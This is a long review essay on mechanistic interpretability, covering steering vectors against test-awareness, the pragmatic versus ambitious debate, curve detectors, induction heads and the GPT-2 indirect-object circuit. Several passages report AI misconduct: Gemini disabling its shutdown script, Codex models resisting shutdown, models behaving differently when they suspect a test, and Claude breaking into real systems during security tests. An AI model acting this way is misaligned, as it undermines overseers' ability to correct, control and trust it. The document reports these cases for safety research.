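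Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. They needed only one pair of contrasting prompts to make it. In its simplest form, the method is

v = h(prompt that suggests a test) − h(similar prompt that does not)
h ← h − αv

where h is the activation at a chosen layer and α sets the strength of the push. Suppose the two prompts give activations of (3, 1) and (1, 1), so that v is (2, 0). With α set to 1, an activation of (4, 5) becomes (2, 5), which removes some of whatever distinguished the test from ordinary use (the numbers are invented). With a vector of this kind subtracted, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved at a rate of about 8%.

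That figure may be misleading, because the vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, and subtracting it would then cause the bad actions instead of revealing them. Nanda and colleagues doubt that this happened, but they consider it important to check. Several other vectors stopped the model from mentioning the test without making it misbehave, so a model that stops mentioning a test may still notice it. The researchers also couldn't simply keep whichever vector produced the most misbehaviour, because the rate would then not measure how the model behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

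Sparse autoencoders did no better than a vector computed from two prompts. The Google DeepMind team had spent much of 2024 improving them, judging them largely by how accurately they reconstructed activations. It later decided that it had learned little from those scores, because nobody knew what a lower reconstruction error would make possible.

This experience led to the team's rule of trying simple methods first. In one project, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving mathematics problems on a computer where it could disable the script that would shut it down. It sometimes did so, even when asked to allow the shutdown. The researchers read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and guessed that it was confused because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took absolute priority, and Gemini always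 complied. They ended the investigation without examining the model's activations. The explanation may not hold for other models, since the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same change.

A proxy task can also test an explanation. Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with its base model. The two differed mostly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over a step. Perhaps the base model could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, they let the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. This recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which is good evidence for their explanation. Readers can appreciate that evidence without accepting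 a theory of features.

Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that a method can do well on a proxy task without solving the safety problem the task stands for. A lie detector that reacts only when a model writes something like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every strategic lie. They advise researchers to keep asking how a method could succeed at the task but fail at the goal, which takes judgement because the score alone won't show it.

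### Anthropic's change of priorities

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described the research of Anthropic's interpretability team as an attempt to lay a foundation for the field, mainly by resolving superposition. In December 2026, Lindsey described the historical aim as fully understanding a network's mechanisms by splitting it into interpretable components and working out how they interact. He reported that over the previous year the team had shifted substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

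Some of the new work monitors models for misalignment that they do not put into words, a growing worry with the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced one tool for this, the natural language autoencoder. One language model describes an activation in writing, and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so.

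The team also traces the causes of unwanted behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. A model that believed the instructions could have typed the same commands as one that suspected the truth and carried on. What Claude "thought" is a practical question because the second model would be much more worrying. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that lasting progress also depends on understanding how misalignment arises.

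Lindsey still sees a role for basic science on model cognition and on how training generalises to new situations. The team now studies cognition at several levels of abstraction, for example with the J-lens, which reads out concepts without first breaking the network into components. This work differs considerably from the method-first programme of 2023, but its aim is still to understand models. Lindsey also works differently from the way Nanda and colleagues recommend. Nanda's team aims to know within about two weeks whether an idea is working, whereas Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not especially helpful before then. The work on Sonnet 4.5 started from curiosity about what would happen if the model thought it was in real use.

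### The argument for full understanding

Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) as a personal opinion four days after the Google DeepMind post. Gao compares the pragmatic approach to fixing broken software by changing settings until it works again. The fix may last, but nobody knows why it worked or what will break it.

The steering vector shows how such a failure could go unnoticed. Suppose a later model represents "this is a test" in two ways, and the vector removes only one of them. The model still recognises the test and behaves perfectly, so the researchers record a misbehaviour rate of 0%, just as they would for a safe model. They could discover the mistake only if they had another way to tell whether the model had recognised the test, which a real understanding of its mechanisms would provide. Gao expects AGI to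 look very different from current models, which would make this kind of failure more likely.

A commenter on Gao's post added that practical tools are also limited because, as Yudkowsky argued, relying on a warning signal teaches models to avoid triggering it. Someone who understood the cause of a problem could correct it directly instead of training against the signal.

Gao argues that ambitious interpretability work does get feedback. Researchers can replace a model's activations with the values that their explanations predict, or ablate everything outside a proposed circuit, and see how much performance drops. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests they can devise, so they use weaker tests and hope to move to stricter ones. Gao cites the shrinking size of circuits as evidence of progress. The well-known 2022 circuit for identifying indirect objects had over two dozen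 attention heads of 64 channels each, or more than 1,500 channels, and left out the MLPs. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

The comparison favours the newer work, because the group trained its models to be easy to interpret, while the 2022 circuit came from an ordinary model. Gao concedes that this makes the two harder to compare, but guesses that the methods could be extended to existing models. The next goal is a fully interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018, from which researchers might learn how to build an interpretable GPT-2. Both would be much less capable than the systems whose behaviour Lindsey's team has to explain this year.

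Gao disagrees with Nanda and colleagues mostly about what a better score means. If a new method raises the share of a model's performance that an explanation recovers from 80% to 90%, Gao would count that as progress. Nanda and colleagues would ask what anyone can do with the extra ten points, because they want to judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks, like everything else. Another commenter doubted that "full understanding" made sense as a goal, arguing that to be sure of any answer about a model, a person would have to rule out hidden structure everywhere else in it, which is more detail than any human could hold in mind. If the term means something less, the commenter could not see how the goal differed from pragmatic interpretability. The commenter still wanted most of the ambitious research to continue, partly because it seemed more likely to apply to very different systems.

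In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo again defended curiosity-driven research, this time citing Newton and Darwin, and objected to considering only plans that would produce results within ten years. Nanda and colleagues grant that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs, and they disagree among themselves about how much of it the field needs. They are arguing about what the next researcher to join should work on, and they expect curiosity-driven work to attract too many people anyway because researchers enjoy it.

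*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post from 2026, predicts that the two approaches will not coexist so easily, because measurable results tend to crowd out understanding. It gives the example of the natural language autoencoder, where nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a description, and the model that writes the description may make things up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their audit findings by independent methods, but a monitor is less useful than it first appears if each alarm needs a second method to confirm it.

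### What the shift means in Kuhn's terms

Some evidence suggests a crisis. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the *80,000 Hours* podcast, reports that Nanda thinks the most ambitious vision of the field is "probably dead". The obstacles Nanda's team lists, such as superposition and the errors of sparse autoencoders, are anomalies that years of work had failed to remove. The team no longer believes that evidence from a model's internals is inherently more rigorous than evidence from its outputs. One long-standing sceptic called the outcome "entirely foreseeable".

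But Kuhn held that scientists give up a paradigm only when they have another, and Nanda's team did not propose a new account of what networks are made of. It still uses directions, probes and occasionally sparse autoencoders. The team lost confidence in a goal, which researchers can give up while keeping most of their concepts.

The field could instead be splitting into a science and a branch of engineering. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that pragmatic interpretability had the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers and that reverse engineering had 100 to 200. These rough estimates predate Anthropic's announcement, but they suggest that the ambitious programme was the larger one even as its best-known advocates were leaving. The ambitious programme has since gained support. In October 2026, Cammarata called for "rapid normal science on the network itself"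 in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that most neurons are understandable after all.

Kuhn thought that scientists, unlike engineers, need not take on a problem just because it is urgent, and can choose problems they have good reason to think they can solve. Much of the work by Lindsey's team falls on the engineering side, because the team has real break-ins to explain. Nanda's team is harder to place. It regards detecting deception in models that reason in vectors instead of words as extremely important, but would rather wait to work on it until it is clearer what such models will look like.

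The most favourable possibility is that interpretability is now mature enough to apply. Anthropic uses it in audits before releasing a model, and researchers quickly put new ideas about the basic unit of a network to practical tests. For example, Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested individual neurons as detectors of harmful text and as steering vectors. A commenter on the Google DeepMind post quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving problems that researchers recognise as acute, and argued that success at proxy tasks shows that a field has become paradigmatic.

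These applications, however, owe little to the field's theories. An engineer who plans a spacecraft's route relies on Newton's laws at every step. The researchers who steered Sonnet 4.5 needed only the idea that a concept is roughly a direction, and those who studied Gemini's resistance to shutdown needed no theory of networks. The Sonnet case may well become an exemplar, since other teams can copy the procedure on similar problems, but they would learn how to run an investigation and very little about how a network works. For now, the evidence fits a split between engineering and science better than it fits a mature field, and engineers are getting results without waiting for better theories.

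## Curve detectors and induction heads as model results

The Sonnet 4.5 investigation may teach newcomers a procedure, but two older results teach them how part of a network works. One is about a group of neurons that detect curves in an image classifier. The other is about induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated patterns in text. Both came from a research programme that started from three claims in *Zoom In*, where Olah and colleagues proposed that:

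1. Features are the basic units of a neural network. Each feature is a direction, meaning a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer, and is often just a single neuron.
2. Weights connect features to form circuits, and people can understand the circuits too.
3. Similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks.

They offered these both as hypotheses about networks and as advice on how to study them. Even the claim about features was controversial in 2020. Many researchers thought it obvious that networks contain meaningful neurons, but others suspected that a supposed dog detector, for example, might only be responding to fur. Such a dispute is easier to settle with curves than with dogs, because curves are much simpler and nobody can list everything that makes a picture a picture of a dog.

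### Evidence that a neuron detects curves

InceptionV1 is an image classifier that researchers at Google published in 2014. It applies each neuron to many patches of an image, using the same weights every time. In an early layer, 3b, ten neurons respond to arcs with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues expected to understand these neurons in a week but spent months on them, as they report in *Curve Detectors* (2020).

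They chose curves partly because curves are only a small step from edges, which almost everyone agreed that networks detect. They also noticed that people who argue about whether a neuron "detects curves" may be arguing about different things, so they defended four separate claims:

- Curves themselves activate the neuron, not something that tends to appear with curves.
- The neuron responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
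- The neuron has no important second function.
- Together, the ten neurons cover every orientation.

They tested the claim about causes with feature visualization, which starts with an arbitrary image and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase a neuron's activation. This produced a curve every time, even when they rewarded the procedure for varied images. Everything in the final image is there because it raised the activation, so this is good evidence that the curves matter. But it only shows what activates the neuron most, and the neuron could also respond weakly to something else.

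They therefore looked at photographs across the whole range of activations, concentrating on neuron 3b:379. Many of the images that activated it most showed clocks, so it might have been a clock detector. To find out, they multiplied each activation in the previous layer by the weight connecting it to 3b:379. These products add up to the neuron's input, apart from a constant, so they show exactly what each earlier neuron contributed. When they turned the contributions into pictures, they saw curves.

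Cammarata then sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing the activations, into curves, imperfect curves, curves facing more than 45 degrees away from the neuron's preferred direction, and images with no curve. The labels matched the neuron well when its activation was strong, but strong activations are rare. The neuron is active on only 11% of patches, and usually weakly. To judge which activations matter, the researchers weighted them by size, so that one activation of 500 counted as much as a hundred activations of 5. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity.

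The researchers attributed the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that activated the neuron by mistake. Their pictures of the contributions showed faint curves in many images that Cammarata had labelled as having none, and he had found such curves hard to judge after looking at hundreds of others. They may be right, but this check is not independent, because the pictures would still have shown curves if the earlier curve-detecting neurons had responded to something else by mistake.

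Drawings avoid the labelling problem, because the researchers know exactly what is in them. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above average. Colour and brightness made little difference. Sharp angles had a weaker effect, which grew as the researchers rounded them off. However, some barely visible changes in a curve moved the activation by several standard deviations, so the neurons detect curves well but are fragile.

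Finally, the researchers rotated photographs of curves. As one neuron's activation faded, another's grew, which supported the claim that the ten neurons form a family. But their coverage of orientations had two large gaps and some smaller ones. The researchers thought that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, helped fill them.

### Reading the weights and writing them by hand

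These experiments show what the neurons respond to, but not how the network produces the response. A small example shows how weights can build a curve out of lines. Suppose a neuron should detect an arch, whose left side rises, whose middle is flat and whose right side falls. Earlier neurons detect rising, flat and falling lines in each of the three places, and the weights from them are:

| Earlier neuron detects | Left | Middle | Right |
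|---|---|---|---|
| Rising line | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Flat line | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| Falling line | −1 | 0 | +1 |

An arch activates the rising detector on the left, the flat one in the middle and the falling one on the right, so the neuron's input is 3. A flat line gives 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. A U shape gives −1 + 1 − 1 = −1, which the network sets to zero. The neuron therefore responds strongly to arches, weakly to flat lines and not at all to U shapes.

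The neurons in 3b work in much the same way, except that they use short pieces of curve as well as lines. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each early curve detector in the layer before. The positive weights in the grid trace the shape of the curve when the two neurons prefer the same orientation, and the weights along the curve are negative when they prefer opposite orientations. Olah and colleagues could therefore read an algorithm from the weights. The pattern rotates with the preferred orientation, so anyone who understands one of the ten neurons largely understands the others. In the next layer, neurons that detect circles, spirals and other rounded shapes use the curve detectors as one would expect.

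The researchers also tested their understanding by rebuilding the circuit. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, describes a small Python program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, following the team's account of the algorithm. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, tested these handmade neurons and the natural ones on the same drawn curves and found similar responses across a range of sizes and orientations. The handmade circuit, which had about 50,000 weights, handled changes in colour and texture less well than the natural one.

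Working handmade curve detectors are much stronger evidence than a plausible explanation of the weights, because a wrong account of the algorithm would probably not have produced them. They show that the algorithm is enough to detect drawn curves, but not that the many small weights the researchers left out are unimportant. A harder test would be to put the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 and see whether it still classified photographs correctly.

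The team did test some other circuits by editing InceptionV1 itself. When they removed a neuron that detects right-facing heads and necks, the network misclassified right-facing animals. By 2020 the team thought it understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, including about 80% of those in the early layers.

### The missing curve detectors

Polysemantic neurons made other circuits harder to read. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in a middle layer that detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads this information over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, which looks like superposition. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the weight between them represents 25 possible connections that a researcher cannot consider separately.

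Researchers later used the curve detectors to test whether sparse autoencoders help with this problem. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained autoencoders on five early layers and repeated the earlier experiment with drawn curves. Some latents closely matched the known curve neurons. Others responded to orientations that no single curve neuron covered, filling several of the gaps.

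Gorton also examined a double curve neuron. The autoencoder split it mainly into three latents: two responded to a single curve, and one still responded to both. To see whether the third was a mistake, Gorton trained two more autoencoders with a higher penalty for using many latents at once. The double curve latent became weaker and the single curve latents became stronger, as one would expect if the neuron stores two features in superposition. But this result depended on the penalty Gorton chose, so it does not rule out a real double curve feature that a high penalty suppresses.

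Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and presents selected examples instead of a systematic survey. The paper is still a good example of cumulative work, because Gorton could check a new tool on a case that other researchers had already studied thoroughly. To make sure it was the same case, Gorton first corrected a popular copy of InceptionV1 that differed slightly from the original in one step, which significantly changed its behaviour.

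The result supports the original claim that features are directions but weakens the case for treating each neuron as a feature. The ten neurons were real curve detectors, but they were not the network's complete set of curve features, even though researchers had studied them more closely than any of its other neurons.

### How an induction head completes a name

Researchers studying language models also started with an easy case. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) studied transformers with at most two layers and no MLPs, which they had found much harder to understand than attention heads. In the two-layer models they discovered induction heads, which work with an earlier head to continue a pattern that has already occurred in the text.

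Suppose a model has read "Mr Dursley smiled. Mrs D" and must predict what comes next. It might split the text into these tokens:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | Mr | D | urs | ley | smiled | . | Mrs | D |
| Previous token | none | Mr | D | urs | ley | smiled | . | Mrs |

In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and adds information about the previous token to the residual stream. The stream at position 3 then records that the token there is "urs" and that the token before it was "D". The bottom row of the table shows what the head adds at each position.

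In the second layer, the induction head computes its query at position 8 from the current token, "D". It computes its keys from the information in the bottom row, so the query matches the key at position 3. If that match scores 5 and the other seven positions score 0 (the numbers are invented), the softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 7), or about 0.95. The head then copies the token from position 3, which raises the score for "urs". Once the model has written "urs", the head attends to position 4 in the same way and raises the score for "ley".

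The mechanism needs two layers because the induction head's keys depend on what the previous-token head has already written. The mechanism also does not require the model to know the name. Elhage and colleagues tested this with a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. Knowing which words usually follow each other in English would not have helped a model predict this sequence, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

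Elhage and colleagues also examined the weights directly. Multiplying a head's matrices together gives a large table that shows how attending to each token changes the score of every token. A copying head should mostly raise the score of the token it attends to. They tested for this with the table's eigenvalues. An eigenvalue is the factor by which the table scales a particular mixture of tokens, so positive eigenvalues suggest copying. The induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues both for copying and for matching the current token to an earlier one, as the theory predicts.

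Positive eigenvalues are not proof of copying, as the researchers acknowledge. For example, the table

−1  −4
 2   5

has eigenvalues of 1 and 3, but the −1 in the corner means that the first token lowers its own score. The case for induction heads is convincing because the weights, the attention patterns and the test with random tokens all support the same account.

### A sudden change in training

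Three months later, many of the same researchers suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*). In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones better. Olsson and colleagues measured it by how much lower the model's loss was at the 500th token than at the 50th.

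"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" covers 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters, with copies of each saved at different points in training. In every model with more than one layer, in-context learning appeared suddenly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. The difference between the loss at an early position in the text and the lower loss at a later one rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at the later position as at the earlier one. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, never improved much at in-context learning.

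The text that the models became better at predicting also fits the hypothesis. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, they got better at predicting names and phrases that had already appeared. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Two things that happen together may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. They let each head mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

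new key at j = s × (key at j) + (1 − s) × (key at j − 1)

The model learns a value of s between 0 and 1 for each head. If s is 0, the key at position 3 in the example comes entirely from "D" at position 2, so a single head can find "urs" without an earlier layer. As the hypothesis predicted, one-layer models with this change did develop in-context learning, and deeper models developed it sooner than without it.

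The most direct evidence came from ablation. When the researchers removed induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all in-context learning disappeared. Removing the heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but the results were harder to interpret because attention heads and MLPs may produce an effect together. They did not ablate heads in the full-scale models.

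Olsson and colleagues graded the evidence themselves:

| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the evidence also includes heads that did more than copy. One head in the 40-layer model attended to the matching words in translations of a sentence. Another handled lists in which, for example, a month followed by an animal had the label 0 and a colour followed by a fruit had the label 3. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. Both heads also passed the test with random tokens. Perhaps an induction head in a large model can match things that are similar in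 meaning as well as identical tokens. But a few examples are not enough to establish how much of a large model's in-context learning depends on such heads.

### Function vectors in larger models

Olsson and colleagues identified the main weakness in their own argument, which is that the sudden change might be when a model learns to combine the work of different layers. Other mechanisms might then form at the same time as induction heads, and in a large model they could matter more.

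Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt tested a rival mechanism in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025). In the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", the answer, "small", does not appear earlier, so a head that only copies tokens cannot supply it. A function vector head instead writes a vector that represents the task, here giving a word's opposite, and later layers can apply it to "big". Yin and Steinhardt ablated both kinds of head in 12 language models and found that performance on tasks like this, where the prompt contains a few worked examples, depended mainly on function vector heads, especially in the larger models.

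This counts against the idea that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models, but the two studies measured slightly different things. Olsson and colleagues chose to measure prediction over ordinary text, where names and phrases often recur and copying helps a lot. Yin and Steinhardt studied learning a task from examples, which is what many people mean by in-context learning. A model could rely on induction heads to predict recurring names and on function vector heads to produce a word's opposite.

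Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads start as induction heads and become function vector heads later in training. This would explain why the early evidence looked so strong. Heads that form during the sudden change could be essential to in-context learning later, even if they no longer work by induction. Olsson and colleagues had warned that their argument was stronger for the sudden change itself than for the end of training.

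### The same circuits in other networks

The claim that features and circuits recur across networks is the hardest of the three to test, because researchers have to distinguish the same thing appearing in two networks from different things that tend to occur together. For example, a fur detector in one network and a dog detector in another would often be active on the same photographs. The evidence in 2020 was anecdotal. Olah and colleagues had seen curve detectors in several other image classifiers, including AlexNet and VGG19, and in networks trained to recognise places instead of objects.

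Induction heads provide better evidence, since Olsson and colleagues found them in every multi-layer model they examined. But they identified the heads by their behaviour on repeated random tokens, and different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. GPT-2 seems to have a second mechanism. At position 8 in the example, an earlier head finds the previous "D" at position 2 and copies its position number. The induction head then attends to the next position, 3. The output is the same as it would be with a previous-token head, but a researcher who expected one would misunderstand the circuit. The behaviour recurs more reliably than the mechanism, so researchers have to check the mechanism again in each kind of model.

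### What the two results taught

Curve detectors have served as an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, because researchers learned to treat new problems as versions of one they had solved. Olah and colleagues found that the same checks worked, with small changes, on neurons that respond to fine detail on one side of a patch and coarse detail on the other. These neurons were unexpected, but they make sense as a way to find an object's edge when the background is out of focus. Drawing test images took much more work for neurons that detect dog heads, though the checks based on weights remained easy to apply.

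The example of curve detectors may also have made networks look tidier than they are. Images contain similar shapes at every angle, so one explanation can cover a family of curve neurons. Text has no obvious equivalent of rotation, so a student who had studied only curve detectors might expect too much order in a language model.

Researchers learned from induction heads how to explain a behaviour by following information from one head to another. The test with random tokens takes little compute and is clear enough for beginners, and ARENA's students still look for these heads. Later work has supported the mechanism and its importance in small models. It has not supported the mechanism's claimed importance in large models for learning tasks from examples, but Olsson and colleagues had rated their evidence for large models weakest. Researchers could therefore correct that claim without doubting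 the circuit itself.

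## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 and how well it has held up

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how GPT-2 small completes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Induction heads are part of the much larger circuit that does this. Casper criticised the explanation for covering only the sentences the researchers chose. ARENA's students now rebuild the circuit as an exercise. Researchers have studied it more than any other circuit in a language model, so it is a good case for checking whether the field's results hold up.

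### Scoring the answer

A token's logit is the model's raw score for it. Wang and colleagues measured

logit difference = logit of "Mary" − logit of "John"

Suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 15 and 12 (the numbers are invented). The difference is 3, so the model gives "Mary" about 20 (e³) times the probability of "John". If removing a head lowers the "Mary" logit to 13.5, the difference halves to 1.5 and the ratio falls to about 4.5.

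On 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference across all the sentences was 3.56. But it gave the right name an average probability of only 49%. The logit difference compares only the two names, so it leaves out how the model comes to predict a name rather than some other word.

### Path patching and the seven groups of heads

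Wang and colleagues needed a second set of sentences in which nothing indicated the answer, so they filled the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The grammar stays the same, but no name occurs twice.

Ordinary activation patching shows that a head matters, but not which later parts of the model it acts through. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find out:

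1. Run the model on the original sentence and the corrupted one, and record what every head writes.
2. Choose a sending head and a receiver, such as the final output or a later head's queries.
3. Run the original sentence again with the sender's output taken from the corrupted one. Hold the other heads at their original values, so that the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs.
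4. Give the receiver the input that results, let the rest of the model run normally, and measure the logit difference.

If the difference falls from 3 to 1, the direct path from sender to receiver was worth two points.

The researchers began at the output and worked backwards. Three late heads raised the logit difference most. They attended mainly to "Mary" and copied whatever name they attended to. In a test of copying, the name was among the top five tokens over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The next step was to find the heads that influenced these heads' queries, and then the heads that supplied those. The finished circuit has 26 of the model's 144 attention heads:

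| Group | Heads | Active at | Job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that the token before was "John" |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went", which also reveals where "John" occurred before |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | Read from the second "John" and steer the name-movers away from "John" |
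| Name-mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name-mover | 2 | final "to" | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name-mover | 8 | final "to" | Copy "Mary" if the name-movers are missing |

Induction heads usually copy the next token, as in the "Dursley" example, but in this circuit their output points to the earlier "John". The S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its position, and the position matters more. Wang and colleagues did not work out how the induction heads produce this output. They also did not explain what the MLPs do, although the model could not do the task without the MLPs.

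### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced all activations outside it with their averages over corrupted sentences that used the same template. They called the resulting average logit difference F(C), where C is the circuit, and the whole model's average logit difference F(M).

Faithfulness requires the two to be close. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.

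Completeness requires them to stay close when the same set of heads, K, is missing from both:

incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, either of which is enough to produce a logit difference of 3.5. A circuit containing only one route looks perfectly faithful. If a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit drops to 0 while the model stays at 3.5, which shows that the circuit left out the other route.

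A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could only test a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads had low incompleteness scores. But when the researchers searched for the worst case by adding one head at a time to K, they found sets with scores of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole logit difference. They reported that the circuit failed this test.

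Minimality requires that removing each head change the result in at least one setting, possibly only after other heads have been removed. Every head passed, though removing the weakest changed the result by only about 1% of the model's logit difference.

The researchers also tested a circuit about half the size, without the backup or negative heads. Its gap from the model was only 0.1, so it was more faithful than the full circuit. It did worse on completeness when tested with random sets and whole groups, but about equally badly in the worst-case search. Using three criteria was an advance on a single score, but nobody had said how well a circuit must do on each to count as an explanation.

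### From case study to benchmark

Other researchers soon used the circuit to test algorithms that find circuits automatically. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, introduced ACDC, an algorithm that works backwards from a model's output and drops each connection whose removal makes little difference. They judged it partly by how much of the earlier hand-made circuits it recovered, and it recovered most of them. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, still checks six discovery algorithms against the indirect-object heads and calls the task the most replicated in circuit discovery. But the original circuit had failed its hardest test, so an algorithm could score worse for finding something that Wang and colleagues had missed.

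*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo et al., 2023) also found parts of the circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium on a second task, which lists several coloured objects and asks about one of them. The two tasks shared 25 of the 32 most important heads. On the second task, the model directed the copying heads towards the right answer instead of using inhibition to steer them away from a wrong one. The overlap is good evidence that at least some of the heads do general jobs that aren't specific to sentences about Mary and John.

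The circuit is now so well known that it makes a poor test for AI systems that do interpretability research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5, when asked about the circuit, described the main groups of heads from memory but credited the work to Anthropic instead of Redwood Research, where most of Wang's team worked.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, made the task part of a Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which also covers arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One half of it compares methods for finding circuits. The starting point is a version of faithfulness:

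f = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (model's score − score with everything ablated)

They found that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals: finding the parts that help a model do a task, and finding every part that affects its answer, including parts that hurt its performance. The benchmark therefore has two measures, both taken over circuits of many sizes. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under f, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between f and 1, and 0 is best. If a method's circuits scored 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3 at three equally weighted sizes, their average would be 1.0, as if they matched the model exactly, but their average distance from the model would be 0.2.

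By the second measure, the indirect-object task in GPT-2 is nearly solved. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best methods reached a CMD of 0.02 on hidden test sentences, compared with 0.75 for random circuits. In Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion parameters, the best result was 0.01 on the same task but 0.18 on hard school science questions. Only three teams entered this part of the competition. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) reported that an attribution method called RelP had the best CMD on three of five tasks in Llama 3.1 and the second best on the other two.

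These scores measure whether a method has found the right parts, not whether anyone knows what those parts do. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) points out that benchmarks had barely addressed what the parts do. The other half of MIB comes closer, because it tests whether a method can locate specific information. Mueller and colleagues found that they could partly separate the position and name signals in the S-inhibition heads. When they assigned each head to a single signal, the best split was three heads for position and the fourth for the name. Separating the signals within heads worked somewhat better. These results support one of the finer details of the 2022 account.

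### How the ablation method changes the score

The 87% figure depends heavily on how Wang and colleagues did the ablation. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit but varied whether they ablated whole heads or single connections, whether they used average activations or activations from one corrupted sentence, and whether they distinguished between positions in the text. The results ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as connections at particular positions, so ablating at that level fits their hypothesis best. That test gave a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

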